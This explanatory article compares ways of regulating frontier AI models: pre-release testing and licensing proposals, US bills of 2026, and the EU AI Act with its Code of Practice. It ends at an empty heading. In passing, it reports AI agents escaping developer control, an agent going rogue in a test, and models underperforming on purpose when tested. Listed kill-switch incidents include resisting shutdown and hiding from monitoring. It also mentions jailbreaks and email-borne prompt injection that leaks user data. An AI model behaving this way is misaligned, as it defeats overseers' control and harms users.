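# Regulating frontier AI: pre-release testing, risk-tiered rules and voluntary codes compared

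## Frontier AI and the proposals of 2023

Frontier AI regulation covers the laws, government testing programmes and company commitments aimed at the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Governments began working on it seriously in 2023. Some politicians and researchers wanted models to be tested, or even licensed, before release. The European Union was finishing a law that imposes stricter duties where the risk is higher. The United States, Canada and the G7 group of rich democracies asked companies to accept voluntary codes. All three approaches are still in use in December 2026, though several of the original texts are defunct.

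A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, from writing code to summarising a contract, and companies can build it into many products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, uses "frontier" for AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of the day, so the models that qualify change over time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 and has long since ceased to be one, although it can still do everything that worried people then.

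*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The group, which included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave examples such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. The word "could" matters because nobody knows what a model can do until it has been built and tested, and many of the precautions they proposed have to start earlier. They suggested that regulators assume the next record-setting model might be dangerous, and look first at models trained with a very large amount of computation. The definition excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones. They thought a targeted law would be better for a system that designs toxic molecules, for instance. They admitted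 that their definition was too imprecise to put in a regulation.

### From training to release

A model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, which set how strongly each simple processing unit in a network affects the next. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. A language model usually starts by learning to predict the next word or piece of a word. Bengio and colleagues estimate that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in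 training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant. The developer then fine-tunes it by training the same weights further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, including examples of good answers. Fine-tuning can also use rewards, in which people rate the model's answers, or a program checks its mathematics or code, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Because fine-tuning takes far less computing power than pre-training, someone who obtains the weights can use it to undo those refusals.

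Last, the developer builds a product around the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Many systems also have filters that block harmful requests or answers. After release, the developer watches how people use the system and keeps changing it.

Frontier AI development has no obvious point at which a regulator should inspect a model. Developers alternate between training and testing, can use a model internally before release, and keep updating it afterwards. A test result describes one version of the weights with one set of tools and filters. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted oversight during development, at release and after it.

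### Open and closed weights

Developers can release a model more or less openly. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and people use the model through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API without giving them the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. People often call these models "open source", but this is usually wrong, because most of their developers keep the training data and code private.

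Open weights have considerable benefits. Outside researchers can examine the model directly, organisations can run it without sending sensitive data to anyone, and other developers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. But the original developer gives up control. A company with a closed model can watch for misuse, block a customer, fix a fault for all users at once or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall downloaded weights. A hosting site can delete its copy, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one will find another copy.

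*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) examines how this loss of control affects ordinary safety practice. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer, produced the framework jointly. It reviews an existing set of safety protocols and finds that many of them assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or reverse a release. Without those options, it argues, a developer should set more cautious thresholds for the test results that trigger extra precautions. It adds that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and skill, so the misuse risk at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

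Keeping a model's weights closed depends on the developer's security. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

### Why 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023), a Reuters report, cited a study by the bank UBS which estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. This widely quoted estimate is shaky because it rests on data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic. The software developer Willison (2023) put more trust in a press report of over 30 million users, which came from two people who knew the figures. Either number is remarkably high for a product two months old.

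OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of the largest models and computing clusters, outside audits, and liability for harm. It had 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

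On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that Congress should create an agency to license and audit AI models. Fortune (2025) contrasted that appearance with another two years later, when Altman asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". On 30 May 2023, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement, which the Center for AI Safety made public in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

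These appeals raised plenty of alarm but gave governments no agreed remedy, and they had less in common than the headlines implied. The March letter called for a halt, Altman wanted licences, and the one-sentence statement in May proposed no policy.

The White House began with steps that did not require Congress to act. In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to a September fact sheet (White House, 2023). In July seven companies agreed to voluntary commitments, including internal and external testing before release and protection for unreleased model weights. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called these commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on the same issues took effect. Eight more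 companies signed in September. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

The EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, describes a rushed effort in 2023 to make the draft cover generative models. That same year, the United Kingdom invited governments and companies to Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety. The table lists the main results of 2023 and a Canadian bill from 2022 that ministers sought to extend to general-purpose AI the following year.

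| Instrument | Date | Issuer | Binding? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) | June 2022; amendments proposed late 2023 | Government of Canada | Would have been | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Interim Measures for generative AI services | July 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies | Yes | In force since August 2023 |
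| White House commitments | July and September 2023 | White House, with 15 companies | No | No federal law has replaced them |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | September 2023 | Two US senators | Proposal for a law | Never became law |
| Canadian code for advanced generative AI | September 2023 | Government of Canada | No | Still voluntary |
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | President Biden | Yes, on federal agencies; reporting duties for some developers | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
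| Hiroshima code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | G7 | No | Still voluntary; the OECD publishes companies' reports |
| Bletchley summit and declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom; 28 countries and the EU endorsed the declaration | No | Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi |
| Political agreement on the EU AI Act | December 2023 | European Parliament and Council | Not until adopted as law | Act in force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |

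### Timing, trigger and legal force

A single regime can fit all three of the usual categories for these instruments, which are pre-release testing, risk-tiered rules and voluntary codes. This is because each category describes a different feature. "Pre-release testing" describes when someone checks a model, "risk-tiered rules" describes what triggers a duty, and "voluntary code" describes whether the law compels anyone. It therefore helps to ask about each feature separately.

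A government can examine a model before its public release, or it can wait and rely on incident reports, fines and lawsuits. Many regimes do some of both. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models signed in 2025, requires developers to assess risks and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to CSIS. Waiting is a weaker option for open-weight models, because developers cannot withdraw the weights after release.

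A rule can be triggered by an AI system's use, size or capability. A use-based rule can impose duties on software that screens job applicants, however small the model inside it. A size-based rule normally counts training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts. A capability-based rule is closer to what people fear, but somebody has to test the model, and the results may come late. The White House commitments of 2023 used a loose version of a capability trigger. Where they mentioned particular models, they covered only generative models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. Many of the promises therefore did not apply to the products that had caused the alarm.

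Current practice in the United States and Europe does not divide neatly into what statutes require and what they do not, so legal force is harder to settle than it looks beside the other two.

Pre-release testing in the United States focuses on a model's capabilities, and no statute requires companies to take part. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reported to find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help, and the White House briefly considered making reviews of such models compulsory. The order that President Trump signed in June instead set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access. CSIS also lists testing agreements between five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that examines frontier models. Although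 testing is formally voluntary, the government can still restrict access to models. Also in June, it used export controls to bar people who were not US citizens from Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

Europe combines a binding law with a voluntary code. The AI Act places the heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the potential to cause large-scale harm. A Code of Practice attached to the Act explains how developers can meet those duties. A company may decline to sign the code, but it must then show by other means that it complies with the Act.

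The accord that six American companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is also voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of its terms as "police yourselves". The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. On paper, this resembles the European combination of a voluntary text and outside scrutiny, but a developer that ignores the European code must still satisfy the AI Act, while Congress has passed no equivalent law.

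## The case for testing and approval before release

The main argument for having governments check models before release is that fines, lawsuits and incident reports come only after someone has been harmed, when a dangerous ability may already be available to anyone who wants it. Anderljung and colleagues set out the fullest version of this argument in July 2023, and later proposals still rely on it.

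### Why waiting might fail

A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but a particular ability can appear abruptly. Anderljung and colleagues cited language models that suddenly became able to do modular arithmetic or unscramble words as they grew. Researchers dispute whether these jumps are real or come from the way people measure abilities. Even without such jumps, a general-purpose model's abilities would be hard to predict, because it can attempt more tasks than anyone can test and users keep getting more out of it after it is finished. Telling existing models to reason step by step, for instance, made them noticeably better at solving problems without retraining.

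Safeguards are also hard to secure. Users have repeatedly found wordings, called jailbreaks, that get round a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Attackers can hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant reading it send its owner's private data to a stranger. Many abilities are both useful and harmful, so a model that writes good advertising copy also writes good propaganda. Developers also cannot train a model to withhold an ability they have not discovered.

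AI abilities can also spread quickly. Leading models cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week people had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although researchers later found that such imitations fell short of the original. Thieves can also take weights before release, which is partly why Anderljung and colleagues wanted oversight to begin during development.

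Anderljung and colleagues supported their case by quoting Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on discovering what a model can do: "You have to deploy it to a million people". But if Amodei is right, a test before release will always miss something, and a careful regulator would also want a gradual release and further tests. They suggested repeating a lighter risk assessment about every three months after release.

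### What approval needs that testing does not

These claims support testing fairly directly. A supporter need only add that tests catch some dangerous abilities, and that developers left to themselves would test too little or withhold bad results. This is plausible, since a delay hurts the developer, while much of the harm from a dangerous model falls on other people. Even a mediocre test is useful, because officials who learn that a model is good at breaking into computers can warn banks and hospitals even if they can't stop the release.

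Approval gives an authority a veto, and the case for it needs several further premises:

- Tests must be good enough to justify a refusal. A test that misses half of all dangerous models still helps a government prepare, but a licence based on that test would give the public false assurance.
- The authority must be able to judge the evidence, and must be independent of both the developer and the politics of the day.
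- Penalties after the event must be too weak to deter the harm. This is easiest to believe for the worst cases, because no company could pay for a pandemic.
- The harm that delays prevent must outweigh the benefits that they postpone.
- A refusal must keep the ability out of dangerous hands for a useful length of time. It achieves little if a developer in another country releases an equivalent model a month later.

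Anderljung and colleagues accepted much of this. They thought licensing was warranted only for the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate, and they warned that it might be excessive for the models of 2023. They argued more firmly for safety standards, reporting duties and some kind of enforcement. They also worried that a regulator without enough experts would end up depending on the companies it supervised, and that regulation could strengthen the leading companies, three of which had staff who contributed to the paper.

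### Five designs, from notice to approval

"Pre-release testing" can mean anything from filing a form to waiting for permission. The table orders five designs by how much of the release decision they take away from the developer.

| Design | Who decides on release | Evidence | If the model looks dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer | The developer's report of its plans and test results | Officials know about it, but need some other legal power to act |
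| Government access | The developer | Whatever officials find when they try the model | Officials give advice, which the developer may ignore |
| Mandatory government testing | The developer, after the test | The government's own tests | The developer receives the results; a separate rule may allow a halt |
| Duty to prove safety | The developer, subject to challenge | The developer's documented argument that it has controlled the risks | The regulator can demand more proof, impose penalties or seek a halt |
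| Approval | The authority | The developer's evidence and the authority's own checks | The model stays unreleased until the authority is satisfied |

Requiring notice is inexpensive and takes little skill from officials, but they learn only about the dangers that the developer looked for. Access to the model lets them look for dangers themselves, using classified knowledge of weapons that a company may not lawfully hold. Making the test compulsory does not by itself give officials a veto over release, because a law can require a company to take a test without requiring it to pass.

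The fourth design, a duty to prove safety, shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Under mandatory testing, a developer can release a model if officials find no evidence of danger, but under this duty the developer must show that the model is safe. Approval keeps the burden on the developer and also makes release wait for the regulator's decision, so an overworked office will delay models that it would let through unexamined under a duty to prove safety. China's security assessments for public chatbots come close to approval in practice.

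Anderljung and colleagues proposed matching the conditions of release to the assessed risk, so a bad test result would not always block release. In their examples, a chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions would need no special limits. For an assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but does not produce new ideas, they suggested close monitoring and restrictions on who receives the weights, perhaps for 12 months. An assistant that could help design vaccines and also predict which pathogens would evade them could be released with identity checks on users and limits on fine-tuning. Only a model whose severe risks nobody could confidently control, such as one able to design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, should stay unreleased, and its developer might have to consider deleting it.

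### The proposals of 2023

The licensing agency that Sam Altman proposed to the Senate in May 2023 belongs at the approval end of the table. The agency would license work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. It would also set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and outside auditors would check compliance. Altman wanted to exempt small companies and open-source projects working below the threshold. At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, favoured a safety review like the one for drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

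People outside the companies were also interested in licensing. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND Corporation, who wanted security guarantees before developers deployed models above a certain size and capability. They also cite an American poll from January 2022 in which 52 percent of people supported government approval for certain AI systems before release, and a later survey in which 70 percent did.

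Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and the Republican who led the hearing, published a short legislative framework in September 2023. It proposed that an independent body license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licensed developers would have to manage their risks and data, test models before deployment and report incidents. Companies would also be legally liable for harm. The framework set no standard for passing the tests, so a licence would have depended largely on whether a company had the right procedures.

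In *Safe before Sale*, published in December 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew lessons for general-purpose models from how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical products. The institute wanted developers to have to show that a model was safe, and regulators to examine the critical evidence directly, with industry fees covering part of the cost. Scrutiny would continue after release.

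President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reporting but not approval before release. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful general-purpose models. The reports would cover training plans, the security of the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. Until the department set its own definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too.

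The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950 that lets presidents direct industrial production for national defence and collect information from companies. Using it meant Biden did not need a vote in Congress, but critics thought it stretched a law about wartime supply. Developers had to report test results, but section 4.2 gave officials no power to reject a model that did badly. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never completed it. Because Biden had created the reporting duty by executive order, President Trump could end it without Congress, and he revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new administration.

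### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Supporters of approval often point out that nobody may sell a new drug, fly passengers in a new type of airliner or run a nuclear reactor without permission. Several features of those systems transfer well to frontier AI. The company knows its product best, so it makes sense for it to supply the evidence. Many of the people at risk never chose to use the product. Regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a product, and can withdraw their approval.

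Controls during development also have precedents. Anderljung and colleagues mention experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate in the United States and fly under restrictions, and holders of dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections. Nuclear regulators can require a permit before construction begins.

The drug analogy is weaker for the product itself, because a pill in a pharmacy contains the same molecule as the pill in the trial, while a developer keeps changing a model after release. Aviation fits better here, since a manufacturer must get approval for a major change to a certified design. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a major change to a model. It is also unclear which uses an approval would cover. The FDA approves a drug for a stated condition and weighs its benefits and harms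 for patients with that condition. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, most of which its developer has not thought of.

Older industries have also mostly settled what a good test looks like. A drug company normally compares its drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, and agrees in advance on what it will measure. Aircraft engineers must show that a wing can bear one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described tests for dangerous AI abilities as largely "bespoke". They wrote that future tests should, among other things, strongly indicate whether a model has the ability in question, but a licensing system that depends on the results would need tests that already do so.

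Harm from AI is also harder to measure. Drug regulators can count side effects among trial patients, and aviation regulators have decades of accident records, but a model might help someone make a biological weapon only once. Meltdowns are also rare, so nuclear engineers estimate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. That method works less well when the danger is a person who keeps looking for a way round the safeguards, because past failures are a poor guide to that person's next attempt.

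Aviation also illustrates how the value of an approval depends on regulators having the expertise to examine the product properly. US officials delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

The experimental aircraft looks like the best fit of these comparisons. Its operator gets limited permission to fly while evidence is still being gathered, and nobody claims that the aircraft has passed a final test. Drug approval is better known, but it relies on a fixed product and an accepted trial, which frontier models lack.

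### The position in December 2026

Pressure for compulsory testing grew during 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. In a September letter to senators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and its allies said that auditing "must be both mandatory and conducted independently" (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies. They wanted examination before both internal and external deployment, and asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell outlined a plan for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026).

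In December, Microsoft joined the call for a legal requirement. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes that companies test their own models, that qualified outsiders assess them, and that governments test the most advanced "frontier-defining" models before release. Governments would be involved partly because officials hold sensitive data useful for testing. The results would inform decisions about what may proceed. Legislation would also let governments apply progressively stronger measures, from extra safeguards to limits on computing power. The proposal goes further than compulsory testing but would not require a licence for every frontier model.

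Microsoft had already proposed licences for highly capable models in 2023, so its position is not entirely new. Large companies can also afford compliance more easily than new ones. But the evidence has changed. Microsoft cites six months of loss-of-control incidents and the discovery of critical software vulnerabilities with AI's help, and concludes that "once-hypothetical risks are now concrete". This helps meet the first condition that Anderljung and colleagues set for licensing, evidence of large-scale risk. Their other condition, that weaker rules would be inadequate, needs separate evidence.

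Hawley and Blumenthal have moved from licensing to testing. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would set up a programme in the Department of Energy. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit models for government testing before putting them on the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for a permanent system, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it (LegisLetter, *S. 2938*). The harder decision about approval would therefore come later. In September 2026, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

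Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, announced in July (Warner, 2026), would also require the most advanced models to be tested in a secure environment before deployment. Reporting of safety incidents would remain voluntary.

Two House bills from the same month focus on stopping a model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large developers to be able to cut off users or shut a system down. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown, and a company that defied the order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime.

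Congressman Ted Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The power in the bill itself is narrower, because the secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred. Qualifying incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage.

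The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. This is odd, because the sponsors announced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had gone rogue during a security test (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Lawyers could argue about whether a test still counts as structured once the agent is out of control, but a dangerous result in an ordinary laboratory test would not be enough for an order.

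The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, would allow a halt before any harm occurs. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the sponsors. The July version does not include government testing before release. According to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The largest of them would also hire a licensed independent verifier with continuing access to their records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

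Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new one. At a hearing, the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The government would therefore bear the burden of proof, whereas in drug approval the company bears it, and a model whose dangers nobody has noticed would stay on the market. But the power also covers models used only inside a company, which a check at public release would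 miss.

Senate negotiators discussed a rule closer to a duty on developers to prove safety. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bill in September (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). It would have let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

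The clearest proposal for requiring approval is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, under which developers would need permission before an advanced model is released. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They compare it with a revised FRONTIER Act and with the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

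## The case for rules that grow stricter with risk

Congress has not passed any of these bills, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted binding rules for frontier models. The rules set out developers' duties in advance and place the heaviest ones on the most capable models. Developers can decide when to release a model without waiting for a licence, but they may later be held accountable for that decision.

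Supporters of this approach argue that rules should be proportionate to the harm a system could cause. A spam filter can do little damage, while software that screens job applicants can treat thousands of people unfairly, and a frontier model might help someone attack a power grid. A single set of rules would be too strict for the spam filter or too lenient for the frontier model.

Supporters also want rules that a company can read before it pays for a training run. Under a licensing system, a company learns whether it meets the requirements only when the authority decides on its application. Binding rules also keep careful companies from losing ground to careless ones. Under a voluntary code, a company that spends two months on safety tests gives a two-month lead to any competitor that skips them, whereas a statute requires both to run the same tests.

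Under tiered rules, officials may learn about a dangerous model only when it is already on sale. Supporters accept this risk because they doubt that the tests or the regulators are ready for licensing. Tiered duties also let a regulator concentrate on the few models that look worrying. The argument depends on someone sorting models and uses into the right tiers, and on duties clear enough for a company to know whether it has met them.

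### Two classifications in one law

The EU AI Act classifies uses of AI separately from general-purpose models, though people often merge the two into one scale. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that Article 1 lists requirements for high-risk systems and rules for general-purpose models as different items.

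| What the Act classifies | Tier | Examples | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Prohibited | Social scoring; building face-recognition databases by scraping the internet | Nobody may sell or use such a system | February 2025 |
| Uses | High-risk | Hiring, credit scoring, medical devices | Risk management, data checks, human oversight, an assessment before sale | December 2027 or August 2028 |
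| Uses | Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output | August 2026 |
| Uses | Minimal risk | Spam filters, video games | Almost none | – |
| Models | All general-purpose models | Any model that can do a wide range of tasks | Documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | August 2025 |
| Models | General-purpose models with systemic risk | The most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | All of the above, plus notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | August 2025 |

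A single product can fall under both classifications. If a software company builds a recruiting tool on a frontier model, the model's developer must follow the rules for models with systemic risk, and the software company must follow those for high-risk uses. The software company must assess its tool before selling it, although for most uses on the high-risk list it may do the assessment itself.

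"Systemic risk" has a narrower meaning in the Act than in ordinary speech. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it must have a significant effect on the EU market. A harm that less advanced models could also cause does not count, however common it is. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than a set amount of computation.

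### How models got their own tiers

The European Commission's 2021 proposal classified only uses of AI, by risk. It relied on the idea that a system has an intended purpose, such as marking exams or steering a surgical robot, from which officials can judge the risk. ChatGPT had no particular purpose, so it did not fit this scheme. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the bill with separate duties for what it called foundation models.

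According to CSIS, national governments' negotiators were reluctant from the outset to put obligations on frontier developers. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these obligations with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. The French and German governments feared that the rules would leave their promising young developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, further behind their American rivals.

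The December 2023 compromise gave each side something. It placed light duties, mostly about documentation, on all general-purpose models and heavier duties on only the most capable. The Act would state the heavier duties briefly and leave the detail to a code of practice. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha later signed that code.

### What the developer of a frontier model must do

The European Commission's text of *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after it realises that a planned training run will cross the Act's compute threshold. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A developer that objects must wait six months and bring new reasons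 before it can ask for a reassessment.

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* sets duties for developers of every general-purpose model, with some relief for open-source models that pose no systemic risk. Developers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, covering how they trained and tested the model, and must explain its abilities and limits to companies that want to build products on it. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), developers based outside Europe must appoint a representative there.

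Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces, adds four duties for the top tier:

1. **Evaluate the model** with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial tests (red-teaming).
2. **Assess and mitigate** systemic risks that could arise from developing, selling or using it.
3. **Report serious incidents** to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, "without undue delay", along with possible remedies.
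4. **Secure the model**, including its physical infrastructure, against attackers.

These articles do not require the Commission's consent to a release. They are also very short, and a developer could read all four duties and still not know how many tests to run or how much risk is too much.

### The Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, answers such questions in about forty pages. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the whole code, and more than 1,400 people and organisations took part, according to the European Commission. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired one of the working groups behind the safety chapter. Markus Anderljung, whose 2023 paper argued for licensing the riskiest models, was a vice-chair of another.

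*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) starts with a safety framework, in which the developer defines measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the current model's abilities, and the developer must estimate when it will have a model that reaches that tier. The framework also describes the safeguards each tier would require. The developer must send the AI Office an unredacted copy.

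Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must look for others too. For each risk, testers must try to draw out the model's full abilities, at least as skilfully as the people likely to misuse it. They must also guard against deliberate underperformance, since a model might do worse on purpose if it detects a test. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

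The developer then compares the results with its own criteria, leaving a safety margin for abilities the tests missed or safeguards that might fail. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

This resembles a duty to prove safety, except that the developer judges its own proof. By the day of release, the developer must send the AI Office a report explaining why it thinks the risks are acceptable, with the test results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided that it first sends an interim report with the main justification. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before officials receive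 the complete evidence.

After release, the developer must keep monitoring the model. If the model is among the developer's most capable, the developer must generally update the report every six months. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

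Under the code, the developer must protect unreleased weights against insiders, outside criminals and other expected attackers. It defines the outside criminals as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the attack. Defending against such a group is demanding for an ordinary company, but a national intelligence agency could spend far more.

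### When an outsider must test the model

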